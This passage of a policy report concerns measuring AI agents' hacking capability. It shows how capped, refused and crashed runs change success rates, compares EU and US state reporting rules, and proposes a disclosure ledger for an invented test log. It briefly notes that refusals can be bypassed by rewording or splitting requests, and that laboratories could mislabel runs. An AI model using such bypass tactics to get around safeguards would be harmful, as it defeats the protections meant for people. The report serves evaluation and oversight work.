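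A weak model would also stay below the threshold. If it succeeded in 10 of 200 runs and the evaluators lost 20 others, the bounds would be 5% and 15%. Sampling error would raise the upper limit to about 21%. A laboratory that finds its upper limits too high can repair its test machinery.

The objection has some force, because precautions delay work. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published eleven days after the first announcement, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold until they met the new security requirements. A laboratory should therefore treat a high upper limit as a reason for temporary controls and more testing, and wait for the results before drawing a conclusion.

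### Releasing a model with its safeguards on

Before a release, the laboratory also needs to know what people could do with the product. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* treats this separately from whether a model has reached a threshold. The company assesses how likely severe harm is once the model is in use, taking its safeguards into account. For this decision, refusals count as observed failures, so the invented model's success rate at ten million tokens is 35.3%.

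That figure holds only if users give up after a refusal. A persistent user would reword the request or split it into harmless-looking parts. If rewording gets past half of the 20 refusals, and those attempts succeed as often as they did without safeguards, there are three more successes and the rate rises to 37.1%. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that developers make a strong case that their restrictions are hard to get around reliably and for long. Sending each request once, in plain words, does not test how hard the restrictions are to get around.

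Removing the safeguards in this example raises the success rate by only 3.5 percentage points, because most of the successes came from requests that the model accepted. A laboratory that looked only at the 20 refusals might think its safeguards were working well, even though the product exceeds the threshold with them on.

Infrastructure faults should stay out of this estimate unless users would meet them too.

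### Comparing models

Benchmark designers usually want a fixed budget for comparing scores. This is reasonable for that purpose, because a model that gets five times as many tokens as another may score higher for that reason alone. The 23.5% rate at two million tokens suits a trend line if every model on the line had the same cap.

*Benchmarks as Software*, the study of Terminal-Bench, describes any fixed budget as an "arbitrary operating point" and recommends setting a reasonable minimum, then checking how much the results depend on it. In its revised version of the benchmark, the minimum was at least 1.5 times the resources that a known correct solution needed. This ensures that the task is possible, but a model that takes a different approach may need far more. Evaluators should therefore compare models at two or more budgets and report any change in ranking.

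They also need to keep the tasks the same. The revision repaired 28 of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks, and the scores of individual agents moved by up to 12 percentage points. The ranking of the 19 agents stayed much the same (a rank correlation of 0.958), though some agents moved by up to three places. An evaluator who compared an old model's score on the old tasks with a new model's score on the repaired ones could mistake the effect of the repairs for progress between models.

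Evaluators should always score every model's answers in the same way, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (a group of nine countries and the European Union). The guide says prompts and settings can differ if the aim is to find out what each model is capable of, since a prompt that suits one model may hold another back. It does not cover evaluations of agents, but notes that many of its practices apply to them.

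A score from a comparison should not be used to decide whether a model is below a safety threshold, because the token cap may be too low for that purpose, as AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens is.

### What an attacker could do for a given sum

For an attacker with a fixed budget, the most useful figure is the chance of at least one success before the money runs out. This depends on how the attacker divides the money among runs. In the invented log, ten million tokens give a 35.3% chance in one long run and between 23.5% and 73.8% in five short ones. The lower figure applies if the system always fails on the same tasks.

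In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance on benchmarks, researchers at Princeton University asked the US government to treat this kind of consistency as an aim of evaluation in its own right. They had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and found that accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025 while reliability improved only slightly. By reliability they mean consistent results, tolerance of small changes in conditions, a system's ability to predict its own failures, and limits on the damage those failures do. They recommend running each task several times (they used five) and publishing how much the results vary for each task.

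The Princeton researchers are mainly concerned with people who depend on an AI system. They point out that a system that is right 90% of the time may be good enough to assist a person but not to work unsupervised. An attacker may care much less about reliability, because the five short runs reach 73.8% only if the results vary from run to run. Low reliability is therefore poor evidence of safety. Evaluators still need the repeated runs that the researchers ask for, because they cannot otherwise tell how much the results vary.

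Reliability matters more when a failure would alert the defenders, and the right estimand is then the success rate of a single run.

A harder problem is that no evaluator can match the budget of a well-funded attacker. In fact, ruling out a small risk takes more attempts than the attacker would make. As in the estimate of cost per success, n runs without a success put the true rate below about 3/n. An attacker who makes k independent attempts at a target has less than a 10% chance of success only if the rate per attempt is below about 0.105/k. Setting 3/n equal to 0.105/k gives

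n ≈ 28.5 × k

The evaluator therefore needs about 28 times as many runs as the attacker, and all of them must fail. At $10 per run, the average AISI paid in its study of long hacking runs, ruling out an attacker with $1,000 would take about 2,850 runs and cost $28,500. Ruling out one with $1 million would cost $28.5 million for a single target.

Few evaluators could afford the second test, so they should state the largest budget at which they have ruled out a success and not claim to have ruled one out beyond it. They can also make the test easier than a real attack, for example by giving the system a hint or starting it halfway through. If the system still fails every time, an attacker with more money but no hint is less likely to succeed, although the evaluators have to judge how much the hint is worth. The problem is smaller when they want to show that a capability exists, because a modest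 budget may produce the successes they need.

### How laboratories word their thresholds

The 25% threshold is invented, and neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's definition of Critical hacking ability contains a similar one. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 of its policy, in effect since July, as current.

| Threshold | Success rate | Budget | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
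| Anthropic: known chemical or biological weapons | None; the model can "significantly help" people with basic technical training | None | None |
| Anthropic: novel chemical or biological weapons | None; the model can replace scarce experts | A team with, for example, "millions of dollars available" | None |
| Anthropic: automated AI research | None; the model can replace all the company's researchers, or AI progress doubles in speed | For replacing researchers, a cost within five times that of the staff | None |
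| OpenAI: Critical hacking ability | None; the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many" well-protected systems, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets | None | None |

Anthropic's remaining threshold, which concerns misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, also gives no rate, budget or number of attempts. The company says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations it will use to decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

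OpenAI's lower threshold, High, is no more exact. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says it covers capabilities that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm. A forum post, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High threshold for hacking "pretty vague" and raises the concern that AI could greatly help human attackers before it automates their work. OpenAI said in August that it would revise the framework, so the wording may change.

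If a threshold doesn't specify a budget, two evaluators can run the same model, report honestly and still disagree about whether it has reached the threshold. In the invented log, choosing different caps would be enough to cause this. The policy's present wording narrows the choice a little, since a "well-resourced team" arguably implies a larger budget than an undergraduate's. But "millions of dollars" would pay for hundreds of thousands of runs at $10 each, and the policy doesn't specify how many of them have to fail.

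Vague wording also has the advantage of lasting longer when benchmarks change. Repairs to the original Terminal-Bench tasks, for instance, could have changed whether a model met a policy's requirement to score below 50%. To get both durability and precision, laboratories can keep the general description in the policy and put the numbers in a dated plan for each evaluation. For example, the plan could treat the threshold as reached if the model solves at least 25% of a named set of tasks within ten million tokens. The laboratory would have to choose the percentage and the budget together, since 25% at two million tokens is much more worrying than 25% at ten million.

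Even with a measured number, deciding whether a threshold has been met can take judgement. Anthropic's threshold for automated research can depend on whether AI has doubled the pace of AI progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's unredacted figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that the company had passed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. In November, Anthropic stated in a company filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Its policy allows this because the doubling can be either observed or expected.

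### Naming one estimand in advance

A laboratory that hopes to stay below 25% could calculate all five rates and publish the 20% or the 23.5%. Matching estimands to decisions might seem to make such selective reporting easier, because each of those rates is the correct answer to some question.

The usual protection is to name the primary estimand before anyone sees the results and to treat every other rate as a supplementary analysis. The International Network describes this kind of preregistration as best practice for AI evaluations. Its version includes documenting and approving the planned experiments and a draft of the results report before the evaluators start setting up the model. For a dangerous-capability evaluation, the plan would have to specify the decision, the threshold, the budget, whether safeguards are on, and which endings count as infrastructure faults.

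The laboratory should also decide beforehand how much the supplementary analyses can influence the decision. If the primary estimate for ruling out a capability is 38.8%, a raw rate of 20% should not overturn it. But if the primary estimate is below the threshold and a supplementary rate is above it, the laboratory should find out why before relying on the primary estimate. This makes it harder to reach a reassuring conclusion than an alarming one, which is appropriate if underestimating a dangerous model does more harm than putting unnecessary safeguards on a safe one.

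Elicitation is hard to plan fully in advance because evaluators often discover only during testing that a model needs a different prompt or more tokens. The International Network addresses this by making such adjustments on a separate set of tasks and keeping the final tasks unseen until the set-up is fixed. A plan may also need to set the budget by a rule instead of a number. It could require evaluators to keep doubling the token cap until a doubling adds less than one percentage point to the success rate, or until they reach a stated maximum. If the success rate is still rising at the maximum, they can report it as the rate for that budget, but not as the model's ceiling.

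## What must laboratories state about unfinished runs, and what should they?

A laboratory in California can publish the 20% from the invented log without saying that 100 of the 200 runs never finished, and still cover everything on the state's list of what a safety report must contain. New York's list is almost the same. The EU's code of practice calls for far more detail about evaluations but also has no separate item for unfinished runs.

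### What the rules require

The most detailed requirements are in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025). The chapter is for developers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models that could cause large-scale harm. Signing the Code is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers can show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026.

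A developer that signs the Code has to give the EU's AI Office a Model Report with all the evaluation results that matter for understanding the model's risks. The report also describes how the developer ran each evaluation, scored it and elicited the model's abilities. It would be hard to describe the scoring of the invented log honestly without explaining what happened to the capped runs. But budgets, exclusions and reruns are not separate items in the report, so developers might cover them in anything from half a sentence to a page.

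The Code comes closest to addressing unfinished runs in Appendix 3, on how to carry out evaluations. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and enough engineering support to find and fix bugs and refusals that might lead to "artificially lowered capability estimates". Such underestimates are also the main objection to the raw success rate. However, the appendix doesn't require developers to report how many of these problems remain unfixed.

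Developers must also supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. If a sample is a whole run, five drawn from the invented log would include at least one unfinished run 97% of the time, so the Office would probably notice a problem. But there is a 44% chance that none of the five would have an infrastructure fault, and five runs are far too few to show whether faults affected 5% of runs or 30%. If the laboratory had deleted every run with an error status before drawing the sample, no faults could appear in it.

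The Code is stricter about safeguards. It requires a Model Report to compare the model's risks when safeguards are in place with its risks when it is fully elicited. For the invented log, this would mean reporting both 35.3% for the product as released and 38.8% for the model without safeguards.

A developer could benefit from unfinished runs under another part of the Code, which exempts a new model from outside evaluation if it is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the earlier one on a set of light-weight benchmarks, apart from increases too small to add material risk. Interruptions can make the two scores more alike, as they can in a non-inferiority trial. The developer must also leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and know of no other difference that could materially increase the risk, but these conditions help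 only if somebody has looked at how the runs ended.

American state laws go into much less detail. *California SB 53* (2025) requires developers of the largest models to publish a transparency report for each new one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The law encourages disclosures that match or exceed industry best practice, but does not require them. These larger developers must also publish a framework that describes how they define and assess capability thresholds, and a rule for counting runs would fit there.

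New York's law will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the amended version introduced in January 2026, requires the same summaries as California's law. It is slightly stricter about the framework, which must describe "in detail" how the developer handles thresholds.

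Illinois will add annual outside audits in 2028 under its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), most of which takes effect at the start of 2027. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, a law firm's summary, describes transparency reports much like California's, again with best practice encouraged but not required. According to Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, the auditors will assess whether developers comply with the law. An auditor who checks a company against its own framework can check how it counted its runs only if the framework specifies how to count them.

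California and New York also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The raw rate of 20% is arithmetically correct, but a laboratory that published it as evidence of safety without mentioning the 100 unfinished runs might still be misleading readers. The laboratory could reply that no accepted standard required it to mention them. A published standard for counting runs would weaken that defence.

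Congress has not passed a comparable federal law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. One of them, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also place government evaluators inside AI companies. Those evaluators could count the unfinished runs themselves if they had access to the logs.

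### What voluntary guidance adds

The July 2026 guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to document the number of trials, the model's reasoning effort, the company serving the model, and whether safeguards were on and why. When they find a fault, they should record it, consider rerunning the affected part of the evaluation, and note any repair.

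Evaluators should also label each log as a debugging, development or final run. Otherwise, a laboratory could drop a disappointing final run from the count by calling it debugging, and a laboratory hoping for a low score could do the same with an alarming one.

The guide leaves out agents, whose runs are the most likely to hit a cap or crash, and refers readers to other work on them, including a US government draft, NIST AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The draft covers agents as well as language models and has a section on analysing and reporting results. The International Network was still citing the draft in July. NIST AI 800-3, a related publication on statistical models, helps evaluators calculate the uncertainty of a score once they have decided which runs to include.

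*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) is the standard closest to this subject. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies about what developers should report when they test models for chemical and biological dangers. The checklist includes the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the elicitation methods, the number of runs and the uncertainty of the result. It also includes what result would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous capability, and whether the developer registered the conditions that would prove its conclusions wrong.

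The standard covers benchmarks, but not studies in which people work with a model. McCaslin and colleagues think that extending it to hacking would be fairly simple. For hacking agents, the line about the number of runs would need more detail. A laboratory with the invented log could report 200 runs if it counted all that started, 170 if it excluded those with an infrastructure fault, or 100 if it counted only those that finished.

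| Text | Budget | Number of runs | Safeguards | Faults, refusals and reruns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code (European Commission) | Part of the description of elicitation | No separate item | Compare risks with safeguards and with full elicitation | Resources for re-runs and repairs |
| SB 53 (State of California) | No item | No item | No item | No item |
| RAISE Act (New York State Legislature) | No item | No item | No item | No item |
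| Guide to automated evaluations (International Network) | Reasoning effort | Number of trials | On or off, with reasons | Record faults and consider rerunning |
| STREAM checklist (McCaslin and colleagues) | Part of the description of elicitation | Number of runs | Safeguards active during testing | No separate item |

### What laboratories disclose

Some laboratories have published part of this information without a law that explicitly requires it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight companies' disclosures with the EU Code's requirements on elicitation. These disclosures included flexible token limits in hacking tests and pass@5 results in tests on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The models, such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, were from 2025 or earlier.

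AISI wants evaluators to publish their limits on tokens, turns, cost and time, so that readers can tell whether a model failed because it was weak or because the test stopped it too early. It wrote in March 2026 that some organisations did so but that the practice was not yet consistent.

Gaps in reporting are very common across AI benchmarks. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the result, such as the maximum number of output tokens. Where a developer and an outside evaluator had both reported results, the outside evaluators had provided 16.6% of these details and the developers none.

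When several organisations reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in about half of cases. Different caps and different rules for failed runs could explain some of those differences, but readers cannot check this when reports omit the details. Developers may document their dangerous-capability evaluations more fully than other benchmarks, because the results support decisions about releasing a model.

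McCaslin and colleagues describe another omission, in which a developer reports only results obtained with safeguards on. The model then looks less dangerous than it would be if somebody bypassed the safeguards.

Small differences in wording can also matter. AISI wrote "every completed run" about GPT-6 Astra, which leaves readers to guess how many runs were incomplete. METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol were more helpful, because readers could see how much the result depended on the rule for handling cheating.

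### A disclosure form

The following form is this report's own proposal and combines items from existing guidance with an account of every run. For the example entries, the 200 runs in the invented log are five attempts at each of 40 hacking tasks, and the laboratory wants to rule out a success rate of 25%.

| Item | Entry for the invented log | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether the laboratory can rule out a success rate of 25% or more | McCaslin and colleagues: say what result would rule a capability in or out |
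| System | Versions of the model and scaffold; safeguards on, except when repeating refused runs | International Network: document and justify the safeguard settings |
| Tasks | 40 hacking tasks, none removed after testing began | European Commission: describe the tests and tasks |
| Budget and attempts | Five attempts per task; 2 million tokens per run at first, then up to 10 million | AISI: publish limits on tokens, turns, cost and time |
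| Endings | See the ledger below | ICH: give the number and timing of each intercurrent event |
| Rerun rule, fixed beforehand | Resume all capped runs; repeat all refused runs without safeguards; do not repeat wrong answers or faults | International Network: record faults and consider rerunning |
| Primary rate | 66 of 170 runs (38.8%); 95% confidence interval 32% to 46%; worst-case bounds 33% to 48% | McCaslin and colleagues: give the uncertainty and the number of runs |
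| Budget curve, safeguards on | 23.5% at 2 million tokens and 35.3% at 10 million | AISI: monitor how success changes with the budget |
| Changes to the plan | None | ICH: say which analyses were planned and which came later |

The ledger accounts for all the runs that started and gives the rule for each ending.

| First ending | Runs | Treatment in the primary rate | Successes | Failures | Unknown |
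|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 40 | Success | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong answer | 60 | Failure | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Token cap | 50 | Resumed up to 10 million tokens; failure if still unsolved | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| Refusal or filter | 20 | Repeated without safeguards, with 10 million tokens | 6 | 14 | 0 |
| Infrastructure fault | 30 | Left out of the rate; included in the bounds | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| All runs | 200 | | 66 | 104 | 30 |

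The ledger lets a reader recalculate the rate under a different rule. For example, a reader who counts refusals as failures can subtract six successes and get 60 out of 170, or 35.3%. The ledger also shows that 30 of the resumed runs were still unsolved at ten million tokens, so 38.8% is the rate for that budget, and the model's maximum rate may be higher.

A regulator could also see from the ledger that the laboratory repeated only the 20 refused runs without safeguards, a method that gives too low a rate if refusals tend to come late. The regulator could then ask the laboratory to repeat the whole evaluation without safeguards.

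Similar forms have helped in medicine. McCaslin and colleagues cite the CONSORT guidelines for reporting clinical trials as a precedent for their own standard. CONSORT includes a flow diagram showing how many patients joined each group, how many dropped out and why, and how many the analysis included. The account of scored and unscored runs for *Accelerate Bench* serves much the same purpose.

The interval of 32% to 46% treats the 170 runs as independent, but five attempts at one task often have similar results. If the correlation between two attempts at the same task were 0.5, the 170 runs would give only as much information as about 65 independent runs, and the interval would widen to about 28% to 51%. The laboratory should calculate the interval from the results for each task, and say that it has done so.

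The 95% interval also does not account for the 30 unknown outcomes. Even if the runs are independent, allowing for both sampling error and those outcomes gives a range of about 27% to 55%. If the laboratory reports only the narrower interval, readers may think it accounts for the lost runs.

Besides the form, the laboratory could attach a file with one line for each run. Each line would give a code for the task, the attempt number, the tokens and hours used, how the run ended, and whether anyone resumed or repeated it. The file would contain no prompts or exploits, but it would let an outside statistician estimate the crash rate, reweight the finished runs, and calculate the tokens and hours used per success.

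ICH says that investigators who meet an unforeseen intercurrent event should explain how they handled it in the analysis and how this changed the quantity they were estimating. For example, a laboratory might discover halfway through testing that its provider has started passing refused requests to an older model. It should then say whether the success rate still describes the model it meant to test. ICH also recommends saying whether each analysis was planned in advance, added before anyone knew which patients had received which treatment, or added afterwards. An evaluation has no exact equivalent of the middle category, but a laboratory could decide how to classify unusual endings before it looks at the scores.

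### Objections to the form

Filling in the form takes time and money. The ledger should cost little, since the scaffold usually records some reason for stopping, but staff have to check that the reasons are right. The longer runs cost more than the ledger. In the invented example, the laboratory resumed 50 runs and repeated 20. At AISI's average of about $10 per long run, these 70 runs would cost about $700. At nearly $100 per run, as in Irregular's most expensive challenges, they would cost nearly $7,000. Large evaluations would cost several times more, and the staff time may cost more than the tokens.

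Laboratories do not need to fill in the full form for every test. ICH does not require investigators to document an estimand for each exploratory objective, and a laboratory could similarly reserve the form for evaluations that help decide whether a model has reached a threshold or can go on sale. The EU Code allows smaller companies to give less detail. The International Network leaves open which practices an evaluator with few resources should prioritize. For unfinished runs, the most useful details for the effort are probably the token cap and how many runs ended in each way, because without them a reader cannot tell what the success rate means.

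The more serious constraint may be the release schedule. McCaslin and colleagues note that companies often write model reports under intense commercial pressure, which makes errors more likely. The EU Code suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations, including time for debugging and analysis. A laboratory that finds 30 lost runs the day before a release will be tempted to leave them out, which is a good reason to decide beforehand how to count such runs.

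Another objection is that a detailed report might help attackers by revealing which tasks the model solves, which wording gets past its refusals, or how much an attack costs. McCaslin and colleagues recommend leaving such details out of the public report, giving them to an independent third party such as a government AI institute, and publishing a statement from that party. California allows developers to remove information for reasons such as public safety or trade secrets, but they must describe what they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years.

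Most of the form is harmless to publish, since knowing that 30 runs crashed doesn't help anybody write an exploit. But attackers could use a list of refusals by task to see which requests the model accepts, and a budget curve for a named type of attack to estimate roughly how large a budget they need. The laboratory could publish totals for refusals and one curve for the whole task set, and give the figures for each task only to a regulator.

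A detailed rule may also be out of date within months. If a law passed in 2025 had required two million tokens per run, that would have seemed generous, but several models have since completed AISI's 32-step range, and none has done so with fewer than 30 million. The form avoids this problem by setting no minimum budget. The laboratory states its cap, how many runs reached it, and whether the success rate was still rising. The list of endings will need updating as new kinds appear, but until then a line for "other endings", with a description of each, would keep the totals correct.

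The EU Code requires developers to update a Model Report when something materially undermines their case that the risks are acceptable. One of its examples is a change in the model's capabilities through an increase in inference compute (the computing power a model uses while it works). A budget curve would help in applying this requirement. If the first report included a curve still rising at ten million tokens, both the developer and the AI Office would know that a larger budget could change the conclusion.

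The objection I find hardest to answer is that laboratories would treat the form as a box-ticking exercise. Reuel and colleagues point out that earlier documentation checklists have not been widely adopted, partly because they make staff re-enter the same information in another format. They propose extracting the information automatically from existing records. This suits the ledger, since software can count the recorded endings and fill in the budgets.

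Automation does not make the labels correct, though. A laboratory can fill in every line of the form and still log the agent's own failures as infrastructure faults, or refusals as wrong answers. Some companies might mislabel runs deliberately. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a warning about safety evidence that comes from the company selling the product.

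An outside auditor therefore needs to read some of the logs. The auditor could read all 30 logs marked as faults in a few days at most, along with a random sample of the rest. If ten of the 200 runs had the wrong label, an auditor who read 51 logs chosen at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. The auditor should choose the sample from the full list of planned runs, because a laboratory that chose it could leave out runs it had already deleted.

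### A full report and a public summary

Two versions of the form could address these objections. A regulator or auditor would receive the complete version, with the file of individual runs and access to the logs, while the public would receive a summary.

The EU already has part of this arrangement. The AI Office receives unredacted Model Reports, except where national security law requires redactions, and can ask for more samples. It could also request the ledger under the existing wording, as part of the description of how the developer ran and scored the evaluation.

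American state laws provide less basis for requiring details about unfinished runs. California receives regular summaries of the risks from models that companies use internally, but its reporting rules do not require developers to submit the full evaluation of a model they release. Auditors in Illinois could fill this gap from 2028 if companies include their rules for counting unfinished runs in their frameworks. The rulemaking section of New York's act might allow the state to ask for more detail without another law.

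Confidential reports have a drawback. Outside researchers found many of the problems with benchmarks described earlier, and they could not have done so from a regulator's files. A regulator may also lack the staff to read thousands of logs, or may be reluctant to contradict a large company in public. The public summary should therefore contain enough for readers to check the main conclusion themselves. For the invented log, it could be as short as this:

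> We made 200 attempts at 40 hacking tasks, with a limit of 10 million tokens per attempt. The model succeeded in 66, including six in which we removed safeguards after a refusal. Another 104 failed, 30 of them because they reached the token limit. Equipment faults ended the remaining 30, so the success rate is between 33% and 48%, before sampling error. We cannot rule out that the model has reached our 25% threshold.

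Reuel and colleagues likewise provide separate views of the same data for researchers and for policy readers. When both versions use one set of records, an auditor can check that the totals in the public summary match the log.
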